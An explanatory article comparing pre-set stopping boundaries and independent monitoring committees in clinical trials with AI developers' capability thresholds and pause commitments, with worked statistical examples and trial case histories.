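# When predefined stopping thresholds are honored and when they are overridden: clinical trials and AI developers

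## What is a stopping threshold, and why set it in advance?

A stopping threshold is a condition, written down before an activity begins, under which the people in charge must stop or change the activity. In clinical trials, researchers decide beforehand what early results would justify ending the trial, and since the 1960s separate committees have monitored those results as they come in. Since 2023, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have published similar rules. They promise to add safeguards if a model proves able to do certain dangerous things, and in some versions to pause until the safeguards are ready.

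### Clinical trials

In a randomized trial, participants are assigned at random to receive either the treatment being tested or a comparison, often a placebo (a dummy pill that looks the same). The groups, called arms, differ only by chance at the start, so a large difference in their later outcomes suggests that the treatment caused it. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor their doctors know who is in which arm.

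The Coronary Drug Project, an American double-blind trial that began in the mid-1960s, compared five drugs that alter blood fats with a placebo. DeMets, Furberg and Friedman, in *Monitoring Committees*, count it among the first trials overseen by a group of outsiders. It enrolled 8,341 heart attack survivors at 53 clinics. According to *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, candidates first took placebo for two months, and only those who took at least 80 percent of it were randomized.

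The results of such a trial arrive over years. An interim analysis is a planned look at them before the trial ends, and a stopping boundary is a value of the trial's statistic, fixed in advance, at which the organizers are to consider stopping or must stop. Three kinds of finding can justify an early end:

- Benefit: the treatment works so clearly that withholding it from the comparison arm is hard to defend.
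- Harm: participants on the treatment are doing worse, or suffering side effects that its likely benefits do not outweigh.
- Futility: the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to completion, so its participants would bear risk and discomfort for nothing.

The standard of proof differs between them. In FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), its guidance to those who run trials, the US Food and Drug Administration usually accepts weaker evidence for stopping on grounds of harm than for stopping on grounds of benefit. (The agency issued a revised text, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), as a draft "not for implementation".)

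In a clinical trial, investigators are the doctors and scientists who enroll participants and collect data. The sponsor is the company, agency or institution responsible for the trial. The monitoring committee (also called the DMC or DSMB) is an independent group, mostly clinicians and statisticians, that sees interim results by treatment arm and recommends stopping or continuing. The regulator (the FDA in the United States) reviews the plans, but its staff generally do not see the interim results.

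Someone has to compare the arms of a trial, because some harms can't be detected from individual cases. The FDA gives the example of heart attacks in a trial of a diabetes drug. People with diabetes already have more heart attacks than others, so only a comparison of the number in each arm can show whether the drug is adding to them. Many trials have no committee, and the FDA does not consider one necessary for most small early studies or for short trials of symptom relief.

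### AI safety frameworks

An AI model's capabilities emerge from training, so its developer tests the model to find out what it can do. A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking these capabilities to required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, described in advance, at which the framework requires action. A pause commitment is a promise to halt training or release if the required safeguards are not in place.

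In an example from a 2024 primer by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, a model crosses the threshold if it can advise a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a biological one. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting that advice. It must also guard the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so closely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or store the model until it can, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

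A capability threshold is much harder to measure than a trial's stopping boundary, which is a number that the trial's statistic has either reached or not. The threshold usually describes what somebody could do with a model's help. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the ideal test would be a controlled experiment to see whether novices given the model succeed in producing and releasing the weapon more often than novices given only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that does badly on these tasks is unlikely to be dangerous in the way described, but one that does well may or may not be.

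### Where the two practices came from

In 1967 the US National Heart Institute, unsure how to organize and oversee the Coronary Drug Project, commissioned a report from a committee under Bernard Greenberg. In the report, which DeMets and colleagues quote, the committee called a board of senior scientists who contributed no data to the trial "almost essential" and recommended a mechanism for ending a trial early. It gave three grounds for doing so: the data had answered the question sooner than expected, the trial could not achieve its aims, or scientific advances had made it superfluous. The committee did not list harm separately, although according to the FDA, participant safety was a main reason for recommending outside review.

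In April 1968 the project's Policy Board recommended that the investigators stop receiving the accumulating results and that a Safety Monitoring Committee review them instead. This committee was barely independent by later standards. Its first members were staff from the institute and the data center, the chairman of the investigators' steering committee, the head of a laboratory that read the electrocardiograms, and one outside statistician.

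Nearly all of the institute's later cooperative trials had a separate reviewing committee. According to *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, periodic review stimulated research on the statistics of repeated looks at trial data. Drug companies were slower to adopt such committees. The FDA wrote in 2006 that few industry trials had used them "until relatively recently".

AI safety frameworks are far newer than stopping rules in clinical trials. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and in September of that year the AI company Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Anthropic modeled its "AI Safety Levels" on the US government's biosafety levels, which grade the precautions a laboratory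 must take with dangerous organisms, rather than on clinical trials. The developers thus borrowed the idea that protection should increase with danger, but not the use of an independent committee that alone sees the results.

### Reasons for deciding beforehand

The statistical reason for setting a threshold in advance is that repeated looks at the data produce false alarms. Each look is another opportunity for an impressive difference to appear by chance. A test designed for a 5 percent false positive rate has a rate of about 14 percent after five looks, according to figures DeMets and colleagues cite. Boundaries fixed before the first look can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. If a researcher chooses when to stop after seeing the results, no correction is possible. This arithmetic applies only loosely to AI, where test results do not usually accumulate into a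 single statistic.

People with a stake in the outcome also judge differently once results arrive, even when they are honest. The FDA holds that organizers who know the interim comparison cannot keep it from affecting their decisions about who may enter the trial, what the trial measures or how large it should be. An AI developer is under the same pressure when a finished model is waiting for release. When Anthropic (2026) revised its policy, it explained that the original was partly meant as "an internal forcing function" that would make safeguards a requirement for launching a model, so that the growing company would have to treat them as urgent.

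Agreement is also easier to reach early. The Carnegie Endowment's primer presents a conditional promise as a compromise between people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who doubt it will ever come, since the doubters expect to have to do little beyond the testing. But some people agreed because they expected the promise to require little of them, and they may stop supporting it if the capability appears.

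Outsiders can check a company's conduct only against a stated rule. If a company ends a trial early on a good result without having planned for it, nobody else can tell whether the evidence was strong enough or the company just liked the result. The FDA therefore typically asks sponsors to submit their monitoring plan before interim monitoring starts, and monitoring committees usually work under a written charter. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it. How much outsiders can check still depends on the wording, because almost any conduct is compatible with a vague threshold.

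People who set rules in advance cannot foresee everything. The FDA concedes that nobody can name every risk of a drug before the trial. Anthropic points out that language models were essentially chat interfaces in September 2023, whereas they now write and run code and carry out many steps on their own. Trials deal with this problem by pairing the fixed rule with a group that can use its own judgment. The protocol for *Influence of Cooling duration on Efficacy in Cardiac Arrest Patients (ICECAP)*, a recent trial of cooling after cardiac arrest, allows the monitoring board to recommend stopping at any time, based on the trial's own data or outside information.

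### What can happen at the line

Because people retain some discretion, "obeyed" and "broken" don't adequately describe what they do with a threshold. An override means continuing, openly or not, after the results have met the agreed condition for stopping. A redefinition means changing the threshold, or the response it requires, before or after anyone reaches it. In practice, six outcomes are worth distinguishing.

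- Stopping when the results cross the line. In a trial the committee recommends an end and the sponsor accepts. In an AI framework the agreed response is usually a set of safeguards, with a pause only as the fallback, so a developer can honor a threshold without halting anything. Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and reports that where it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold it applied the safeguards anyway.
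- Continuing with stated reasons. This is an open override, and others can examine the reasons.
- Disregarding the rule. The work goes on and nobody accounts for it. A trial offers two openings for this, since the committee may ignore its boundary and the sponsor may ignore its committee, whose role is advisory.
- Redefining the rule. Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, and substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone.
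- Leaving a crossing undeclared. A committee that receives stale data may not know that the trial has passed a boundary. With a capability threshold, somebody has to judge that the model meets the description, and can put off judging. The judgment can be a fine one. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10, 2026 Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-accelerated research met on the strength of what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model did not meet it.
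- Stopping although no line was crossed. Later that month Anthropic put off its next frontier model by six weeks, as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The last example is mixed, because the company had declared a threshold met three weeks earlier. But the measures it had planned for that threshold were things like security research, fuller logging of its own AI development and published risk reports. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's actions as voluntary first steps toward a framework that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would like to see in law. He still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible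 and undesirable".

Redefinition is the hardest of the six to judge, but trial practice offers a useful test. The FDA has little difficulty with a protocol change if the people proposing it have not seen the interim comparison, but if they have, the credibility of the whole trial may suffer. An AI developer is never blind in this way, because the company that revises the threshold also holds the test results. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it knew and stated that some of its models had clearly approached the old thresholds. The revision could still be sound, but its merits have to rest on the published argument because Anthropic already knew the results.

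Continuing past a stopping threshold is not always a failure. A drug may cross the boundary for benefit just as a worrying side effect begins to show. The FDA expects the committee to use its own judgment in such cases, and the committee may well decide that it needs more data to weigh the benefit against the risk. DeMets and colleagues also warn that if a trial ends on evidence too thin to change medical practice, its participants will have taken risks for nothing. After collecting 29 case studies, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006) concluded in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials* that "no single rule or algorithm" can replace a committee's wisdom and judgment. Such an override is tolerable because the people deciding have no stake in the result and put their reasons on record. An AI developer that continues past its own threshold can record its reasons, but it cannot easily have the decision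 made by people with no stake in the result.

The opposite mistake is to credit a sponsor or developer with honoring a rule that was never triggered. Monitoring committees most often recommend that a trial continue as designed, and a trial that runs to its planned end without approaching a boundary gives no evidence of what its sponsor would have done at one. The same is true of a developer whose models have stayed well short of a threshold. Anthropic left the safeguards for its higher levels, ASL-4 and above, largely undefined, and it restructured the policy before reaching them. Its original promise to pause if it could not provide those safeguards was therefore neither kept nor broken.

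## How are stopping boundaries for clinical trials calculated?

Statisticians calculate most stopping boundaries using the z-statistic, the difference between the trial's arms divided by its standard error (roughly, the amount by which the difference would vary by chance). If a treatment does nothing, z lands beyond 1.96 in either direction only 5 percent of the time. Researchers who analyze their data once, at the end, can therefore treat a z beyond 1.96 as significant and accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive, called the type I error rate, or alpha (α). The p-value expresses the same evidence as a probability, and a z of 1.96 corresponds to a p of 0.05.

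### Why unadjusted looks mislead

Early in a trial, a few patients can change z substantially. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which the treatment had no effect and each patient in either arm had a 30 percent chance of doing well. With 143 patients in each arm, 45 had done well in one and 29 in the other, which gives a p of 0.042. The same 16-patient gap at the planned end of the trial would give a p of 0.212. Researchers who stopped at the first p below 0.05 would have wrongly reported that the treatment had an effect.

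The 14 percent risk of a false positive after five looks, mentioned earlier, assumes that the looks are equally spaced. According to the University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of lecture notes, the risk is 8.3 percent with two such looks and 24.8 percent with twenty, and researchers who look often enough are certain to get a false positive eventually. Five unrelated tests would carry a 22.6 percent risk. The risk is lower for five looks at one trial because each look includes the data from the earlier ones. When the looks are far apart, the earlier data make up very little of the later total, so looking after 10 and 10,000 patients carries almost the same risk as running two separate trials.

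### Three classic boundaries

Three methods from the 1970s hold the risk over the whole trial to 5 percent by raising the required z at some or all of the looks. For five equally spaced looks they give these values:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.00 |
| 5 (final) | 2.41 | 2.04 | 1.96 |

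Pocock's boundary, published in 1977, is the same at every look. The statistician uses a computer to find the value c that z would reach at one or more looks in only 5 percent of trials of a useless treatment. With five looks, c is 2.413, which corresponds to a p of 0.0158. The drawback is that a trial that finishes with a z of 2.2 fails under Pocock's rule, although it would have succeeded if nobody had looked early. According to the University of Washington notes, Pocock recommends against his own procedure.

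O'Brien and Fleming's boundary of 1979 starts very high and falls. At look i the threshold is

a / √i

where a is 4.562 for five looks, so the threshold at the fourth look is 4.562 / 2, or 2.28. The reason for this shape is easier to see on another scale. Let t be the information fraction, the share of the planned data already in hand (in a survival trial, deaths so far divided by deaths planned). Multiplying z by √t gives a quantity called the B-value, which behaves like a running total of the evidence. If the rest of the data show no difference between the arms, the B-value stays where it is, and at the end of the trial it equals z. On this scale the O'Brien–Fleming boundary is a flat line at 2.04. A committee that follows it stops early only when the result would remain significant even if all the later data were neutral.

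The Haybittle–Peto rule is the oldest and simplest. The committee considers stopping only if z reaches 3, and the final analysis uses the ordinary 1.96. Because the final standard is unadjusted, the rule holds the error rate to 5 percent only approximately, as *Sequential methods and trial protocols* notes. A later version corrects this by setting a one-sided p threshold of 0.001 at each interim look and subtracting 0.001 from the final threshold for each, so that with five looks the final threshold falls from 0.025 to 0.021. This works whatever the timing of the looks. However, the required z drops sharply at the final analysis, so a trial can, oddly, fall short of stopping with a z of 2.9 at the fourth look and then succeed with a z of 2.1 at the fifth. O'Brien–Fleming is the steepest descending boundary that avoids this.

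### Spending the error gradually

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's methods both require the organizers to fix the number of looks and space them equally. Committees meet when their members are free, and deaths don't arrive on schedule. In 1983 Lan and DeMets proposed fixing something else in advance: how much of the permitted error the trial may have used up by any point. Their spending function, written here as A(t), rises from zero at the start to the full α at the end. The most popular version imitates O'Brien–Fleming. For a one-sided α of 0.025 (the half of the 5 percent that concerns benefit) it is

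A(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414 / √t)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed z falls below x.

The University of Washington notes give the example of a trial planned for 200 deaths. The committee first meets after 58 deaths, so t is 0.29 and the formula allows an error probability of 0.0000315. A useless treatment would produce a z above 4.00 with that probability, so 4.00 is the first boundary. The second meeting comes after 110 deaths, when t is 0.55 and the cumulative allowance is 0.0025. A computer then finds the second boundary, 2.81, by setting a useless treatment's total chance of crossing at either meeting to 0.0025. At 200 deaths the formula allows the full 0.025, and the same procedure gives a boundary of 1.97.

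A spending function that imitates Pocock uses up the error much faster:

A(t) = α × ln[1 + (e − 1)t]

After 58 deaths it would have released about 0.010, and the first boundary would be about 2.32 instead of 4.00. With either function, the committee may add or move a meeting as long as the choice does not depend on the results so far. If members call an extra meeting because the last z looked promising, the calculation no longer holds.

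Early looks also increase the number of patients a trial needs. In one example from the notes, a trial with a single analysis needs 165 patients per arm to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. With four looks, it needs 168 per arm under O'Brien–Fleming spending and 195 under Pocock spending.

### One trial under three rules

An invented trial shows how much depends on the choice. Equal numbers of patients receive a drug or a placebo, and the committee looks after every 50 deaths, up to 250. If the drug does nothing, about half the deaths should fall in each arm. With equal arms the variance is about a quarter of the total deaths, an approximation given in *Practical methods for incorporating summary time-to-event data into meta-analysis*, so

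z = (placebo deaths − half of all deaths) / √(all deaths / 4)

At the second look there have been 60 deaths on placebo and 40 on the drug. The excess over an even split is 10, so z is 10 / √25, or 2.0. That passes the unadjusted standard of 1.96 but crosses none of the three boundaries. At the third look the count is 90 to 60, and z is 15 / √37.5, or 2.45. This is past Pocock's 2.41 but short of O'Brien–Fleming's 2.63 and Haybittle–Peto's 3.00. A committee using Pocock's boundary would have grounds to stop and announce a benefit, while committees using either of the others would continue the trial.

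If the deaths keep splitting 60 to 40, z reaches 2.83 at the fourth look, enough for O'Brien–Fleming, and 3.16 at the end, enough for Haybittle–Peto. All three committees reach the same conclusion, after 150 deaths under Pocock's rule, 200 under O'Brien–Fleming and 250 under Haybittle–Peto. If the last 100 deaths instead split evenly, the trial ends at 140 to 110 with a z of 1.90. The drug then fails under either of the stricter rules, although it would have succeeded under Pocock's rule 100 deaths earlier.

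Each of these committees followed its rule, so saying that a sponsor "followed its stopping rule" means little without specifying the rule. Anyone who could choose the rule after the third look could also choose whether the trial stopped.

Real trials show the same dependence. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after stroke, which stopped for benefit when 174 of 690 planned patients had completed follow-up. The p was 0.004, and the trial's own spending function set the one-sided boundary at 0.0125. The O'Brien–Fleming function would have set it below 0.00001 at that point, and the trial would have continued. (The estimated benefit barely changed once the investigators included the other patients already enrolled, though effects found at early stops tend to be exaggerated.)

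*Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied different stopping rules to a completed myeloma trial. The rules used the hazard ratio, where values below 1 favor the new treatment, and a ratio above the futility boundary would have stopped the trial. Under O'Brien–Fleming spending, the ratio at the second look was 0.87 and the boundary was 0.88, so the trial would have continued. Pocock spending needed a larger trial, so its second look came later. The ratio was then 0.88 and the boundary was 0.85, so the trial would have stopped.

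Wittes (2022), in *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines*, treats the choice of boundary as a message from the organizers to their committee. In this view, organizers who choose Pocock's boundary are telling members to stop as early as they can, while those who choose O'Brien–Fleming's are telling them not to. A boundary that Wittes attributes to Yusuf is the strictest of the three and requires a z of 4 at two looks in a row.

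### Why boundaries for harm are often looser

The boundaries described so far apply when z points toward benefit. A trial can also have a boundary for harm, which need not be as strict. A false finding of benefit can put a useless drug into general use, whereas a false finding of harm means losing a drug that might have worked. Waiting for strong proof of harm also means that more participants may be hurt.

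The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent sudden death after a heart attack. Its investigators were so confident of a benefit that they proposed testing only for benefit, at a one-sided α of 0.05. The monitoring board cut this to 0.025 and added a harm boundary, also at 0.025, with a spending function that spent the allowed error at a steady rate from the start. By April 1989 there had been 48 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests, only 16 percent of the number expected by the end of the trial, and 35 of them were among patients on the drugs. The z-statistic was −3.22, past the harm boundary of −2.97.

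If the board had used an O'Brien–Fleming function for harm, the boundary at that stage would have been beyond −5, far from the observed result. The high early thresholds that guard against claiming benefit too early would have kept patients on a lethal treatment. The board dropped two of the drugs. For CAST II, the follow-up trial of the remaining drug, it allowed an error of 0.05 for harm and 0.025 for benefit.

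### Conditional power and futility

To judge futility, a committee has to estimate how the trial would end. Conditional power is the probability of a significant final result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come. Walter, Han and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early*, give a formula that, in terms of the B-value, becomes

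conditional power = 1 − Φ( [1.96 − B − (1 − t)θ] / √(1 − t) )

Here θ is the expected z at the end of a full trial if the assumption about the treatment is right. The numerator is the distance still to cover after the expected gain from the remaining data. The denominator is how much chance variation those data can add.

If the invented trial instead had 78 deaths on placebo and 72 on the drug at the third look, t would be 0.6, z would be 0.49 and B would be 0.38. If the designers planned for a θ of 3.24, the usual figure for 90 percent power, and the committee still believes in it, conditional power is 33 percent. If the committee assumes that the weak trend will continue, θ is 0.63 and conditional power is 2 percent. Walter and colleagues report typical stopping thresholds of 10 to 15 percent when the calculation uses the original effect. This trial's 33 percent is above that range, so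 it would continue, even though it looks hopeless on the current trend.

Such an assumption mattered in two trials of aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen planned to declare futility if conditional power fell below 20 percent in both trials, using pooled data from the two to calculate it for each. The results were 0 percent and 12 percent, and Biogen stopped the trials. But the data from one trial suggested harm, while the data from the other suggested benefit. Wittes shows that the trial that suggested benefit had a conditional power of 59 percent when calculated from its own data alone. The FDA acknowledged that Biogen had followed its plan but said it would have been "more appropriate" not to declare futility.

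A futility rule can also set a boundary on p, as in SHINE, a trial of intensive blood sugar control after stroke. At the first interim look, the committee was to consider stopping only if p was at least 0.949, meaning almost no difference between the arms. By the fourth look the threshold had fallen to 0.293, and the trial stopped at that look with 1,151 of its 1,400 planned patients. *Design and Analysis of group-sequential clinical trials* (2021) warns that when a treatment takes time to work, a strict futility rule may end the trial before the effect can appear.

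### Binding and non-binding rules

A statistician who adds a futility boundary has to decide whether to assume that the committee will obey it. Consider a trial with one interim look, where f is the futility boundary, e the boundary for benefit and c the threshold at the end. If the futility rule is non-binding, the chance of a false positive is

P(Z₁ > e) + P(Z₁ ≤ e and Z₂ > c)

and f does not appear, because the calculation allows for a committee that ignores it. If the rule is binding, the second term covers only trials that got past the futility boundary:

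P(Z₁ > e) + P(f < Z₁ ≤ e and Z₂ > c)

A binding futility rule stops trials of useless treatments that start badly but would have finished well by luck. This brings the false positive rate below the permitted 5 percent, so the designers can lower the threshold for success. If the committee then continues a trial that has crossed the futility boundary, a useless treatment can still finish well by luck, and it now has an easier threshold to meet. *An introduction to group sequential methods* (2023) points out that this raises the true error rate above 5 percent. Ignoring a non-binding boundary does not push the error rate above that limit.

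Making a futility rule binding removes the committee's freedom to continue the trial, often for only a small reduction in the false-positive rate. In an example from *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023), obeying the futility rule lowered the rate from 1.85 percent to between 1.56 and 1.73 percent, depending on how strict the rule was. For one of the designs in *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (2026), the highest false-positive rate was 2.41 percent with a non-binding rule and 2.40 percent with a binding one.

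FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline written with regulators from other countries, generally recommends non-binding futility rules because the decision to stop often has to account for safety and other results that no formula covers. Wittes gives the same advice more bluntly. Non-binding rules lose some statistical power because they will stop a few trials of treatments that work, and designers can't lower the efficacy threshold to compensate.

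Continuing a trial past a boundary for benefit does not raise the false-positive rate, because the 5 percent rate already includes every ineffective treatment that crosses the boundary at any look, whatever the committee does next. The rate does rise if a sponsor stops the trial before reaching the boundary and claims a benefit anyway. Committees can therefore override most boundaries to collect more data without raising the false-positive rate, but whether they should depends on how it would affect the patients.

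### Rules triggered by a single event

Dose-escalation studies, among the first tests of a drug in people, work differently. Researchers give a small group a low dose, then give the next group a higher one, and the protocol may require them to stop after a single severe reaction. There may be no comparison arm and no z-statistic, and there is no overall error rate to divide among interim analyses. Ciolino and colleagues note that interim analyses in such early studies usually concern safety and use small samples.

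Waiting for statistical proof here would mean injuring more people, so the researchers accept false alarms. A group with no reactions offers little reassurance, because a reaction that affects one recipient in five will not appear in a three-person group about half the time.

A rule of this kind needs no calculation, but applying it takes more judgment than applying a boundary on z. Someone has to decide how severe the reaction was and, if the protocol counts only reactions to the drug, whether the drug caused it. Doctors may disagree about whether a patient's liver trouble counts, whereas statisticians with the same data will agree on whether z has reached 2.41.

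## Who decides whether a trial stops?

In most trials the sponsor decides. The FDA describes the monitoring committee as advisory "in almost all cases", and says the agency itself will "rarely, if ever" tell a sponsor which decision to make. The people who know the results therefore cannot stop the trial, and the people who can stop it normally don't know the results until the committee tells them. In a typical blinded trial in the United States, the roles are as follows:

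| Who | Sees interim results by arm? | Power over the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unblinded statistician | Yes | None; prepares the analyses |
| Monitoring committee | Yes | Recommends stopping, continuing or changing the trial |
| Steering committee | No | Helps run the trial; decides on stopping if the sponsor has delegated this |
| Sponsor | No | Decides |
| Institutional review board (a hospital's or university's ethics committee) | No | Can withdraw approval at the sites it oversees |
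| FDA | Generally no | Can order a clinical hold |

### From the statistician to the sponsor

Before an interim analysis, a panel of doctors often checks whether each reported heart attack or stroke meets the protocol's definition, without knowing which treatment the patient received. A statistician then matches the outcomes to the treatments.

The FDA prefers that the statistician who handles the interim analyses come from outside the sponsor and have no part in running the trial. If the trial's leaders are discussing whether to change the entry criteria, a statistician who knows which choice would favor the drug may give something away, even without speaking. But the trial's main statistician knows the study best, and the agency conceded in 2006 that using that person had "worked well, for the most part". It suggested that a main statistician who takes on the interim analyses should hand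 the management of the trial to a colleague.

The statistician's report usually has two parts. The open part, which the sponsor may read, covers matters such as enrollment, dropouts and late data, with the arms pooled. The closed part compares outcomes between the arms. Meetings are divided the same way. Company representatives, investigators and sometimes FDA staff may attend the open session, but normally only the members and the unblinded statistician stay for the closed one. If a sponsor insists on sending someone to the closed session, the FDA recommends letting the members meet alone afterwards.

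Printed reports to a trial's data monitoring committee often label the arms A and B, so that a lost copy doesn't reveal which treatment is which. The FDA still wants committee members to know which arm is which. Otherwise they could not require less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, or weigh a drug's side effects against its advantages.

After its closed session, the committee gives the sponsor its recommendation. If the members want to stop or change the trial, the FDA advises them to explain why in writing and in person, and to release only the data the sponsor needs to decide. The sponsor may reject the recommendation, in which case the trial's integrity is better protected if few of its staff have seen the data.

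In some trials the recommendation goes instead to a steering committee, which is made up of investigators, outside experts and usually representatives of the sponsor. The FDA says in its 2024 draft that this committee "should always be blinded to outcomes by study arm".

A sponsor that rejects a safety warning cannot easily conceal it. When a committee reports an excess of serious, unexpected events, the sponsor must investigate. If it concludes that the drug is responsible, it must tell the FDA and the investigators, who inform their review boards. A review board may also act directly on the committee's recommendation. The FDA can request the minutes of the committee's closed sessions after the trial ends. These duties mostly concern harm, so a sponsor can more easily disregard advice to stop for futility.

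### Charters and conflicts of interest

The committee's written operating procedures are set out in a charter, which either the sponsor or the committee drafts and the other agrees to. The charter normally covers when the committee meets, who may attend, who sees which data and how the sponsor checks members for conflicts of interest. The committee should review the stopping boundaries before they become final, so that its members agree in advance to be guided by them.

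The FDA asks for more detail in its 2024 draft. The charter should list the recommendations the committee may make and define a quorum. It should also state how the sponsor can remove members or disband the committee, and how the FDA will learn the reasons. Without such a provision, a sponsor that disliked its committee's advice could look for a new committee. The agency wants every member to agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first participant enrolls.

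The sponsor generally picks the members, defines their task and pays them, so the FDA accepts that committees are "rarely, if ever, entirely independent". Its recommendations aim to remove the most serious conflicts:

- Apart from payment for serving, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the trial's commercial sponsor. In the draft, the FDA extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors.
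- Members should not be investigators in the same trial, because a doctor who knows which arm is ahead may start to choose or monitor patients differently.
- People with well-known, strong views on the treatment are usually poor choices, even if they have no money at stake.

If a sponsor applies conflict-of-interest rules too strictly, it may exclude the people who know most about the disease, since many of them have worked with companies in the field. The FDA therefore recommends that sponsors exclude people with serious conflicts and disclose lesser conflicts to the whole committee. A committee can have as few as three members, so one poor appointment can matter a great deal.

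### Why the sponsor does not see the results

Sponsors often have understandable reasons for wanting to see interim results, such as deciding whether to build a factory or start the next trial. The FDA advises against it, partly because results leak. Even an employee who tells nobody may reveal them through a facial expression. Executives who knew the results could also face problems under securities law, which a company avoids by not letting them see the results.

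The larger problem is that a sponsor that has seen interim results can no longer credibly amend the protocol if, for example, a rival drug wins approval or production runs into trouble. Nobody can measure how much the results influenced the amendment or correct for that influence statistically.

The FDA suggests that a sponsor with a compelling need for information send the committee written questions, preferably ones the committee can answer with yes or no. Only a few of the sponsor's employees should see the answers, and they should then stay out of the trial's management. The agency allows a broader exception for trials of treatments expected to have severe side effects, where the sponsor may have to monitor the safety data continuously.

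### What the regulator can do

The FDA rarely decides whether a trial stops or continues, but it can impose a clinical hold, an order that a trial may not start or continue. Federal regulations allow a hold if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if the sponsor has supplied too little information to judge the risk. The FDA can also impose a hold on a later-stage trial if its design plainly cannot answer the trial's question. While an ongoing trial is on hold, the sponsor may not enroll anyone new, and existing participants must stop receiving the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

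A sponsor's pause and a regulator's hold can overlap, as they did in the trials of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine. The company paused its trials worldwide in September 2020 after a British volunteer developed a serious neurological illness. British regulators let the British trial resume within days, but the FDA did not let the American trial restart until late October.

A decision like that does not depend on a stopping boundary. Without the comparison between the arms, FDA staff have to rely on individual cases, animal studies or results from other trials. If they know of a danger that the monitoring committee may have missed, the FDA can ask the sponsor to arrange a meeting with the committee. The agency prefers to give the committee the information and let its members weigh it against the trial's own results.

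### The official guidance in late 2026

The FDA's 2006 guidance on monitoring committees is still current. A 2024 revision would replace it, but the FDA says the revision is "not final nor is it in effect". Neither text is binding. US regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research in which doctors may enroll patients who cannot give consent.

The FDA revised its advice because smaller trials now use committees too, some committees oversee a drug's whole development program, and others help run adaptive trials. In an adaptive trial, the design can change in response to the results, following a plan made in advance. The FDA suggests that such a trial may need a separate committee to handle these changes, so that the monitoring committee can concentrate on safety. Whichever committee handles the changes should follow the agreed plan rather than invent changes after seeing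 the data.

Two guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry write common standards, are also relevant. E6(R3), the general standard for conducting trials, became final in January 2025 and keeps the usual arrangement, in which the committee recommends and the sponsor decides. On June 3, 2026, ICH adopted an annex on less conventional trials, such as those that use routine health data. The annex takes effect in the European Union on January 15, 2027, according to *EMA publishes Consolidated ICH E6(R3) Guideline*. The other guideline, E20, is a draft on adaptive trials. The FDA published it as *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) in September 2025, marked "not for implementation".

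### Two hormone trials, two ways of stopping

The Women's Health Initiative, a large research program run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), included two trials that tested whether hormone therapy would prevent heart disease in women past menopause. In each trial, the women took either hormones or a placebo. Both trials stopped early, but the decisions to stop them were made in different ways.

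One trial gave estrogen plus progestin to women with a uterus, in a study of 16,608 participants. Its organizers thought the treatment might increase breast cancer, so they set a boundary for that harm. They also combined several serious outcomes into a global index to assess whether the treatment was doing more harm than good overall. At the review on May 31, 2002, the z-statistic for breast cancer was −3.19, well past the boundary of −2.32, and the index also indicated harm. The monitoring board recommended stopping, and the NIH agreed. The women were told to stop their pills that July, after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5.

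The other trial gave estrogen alone to 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. Estrogen increased strokes by about 12 a year for every 10,000 women and reduced hip fractures, but made little difference to heart disease. Breast cancer, the reason for ending the combined trial, was if anything less common among women taking estrogen. The results had not crossed any stopping boundary, and the board could not agree on whether to stop the trial.

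The NIH ended the treatment in February 2004, about a year early. It considered the extra strokes unacceptable in healthy women taking a drug to prevent disease, and it doubted that another year would show a benefit for the heart.

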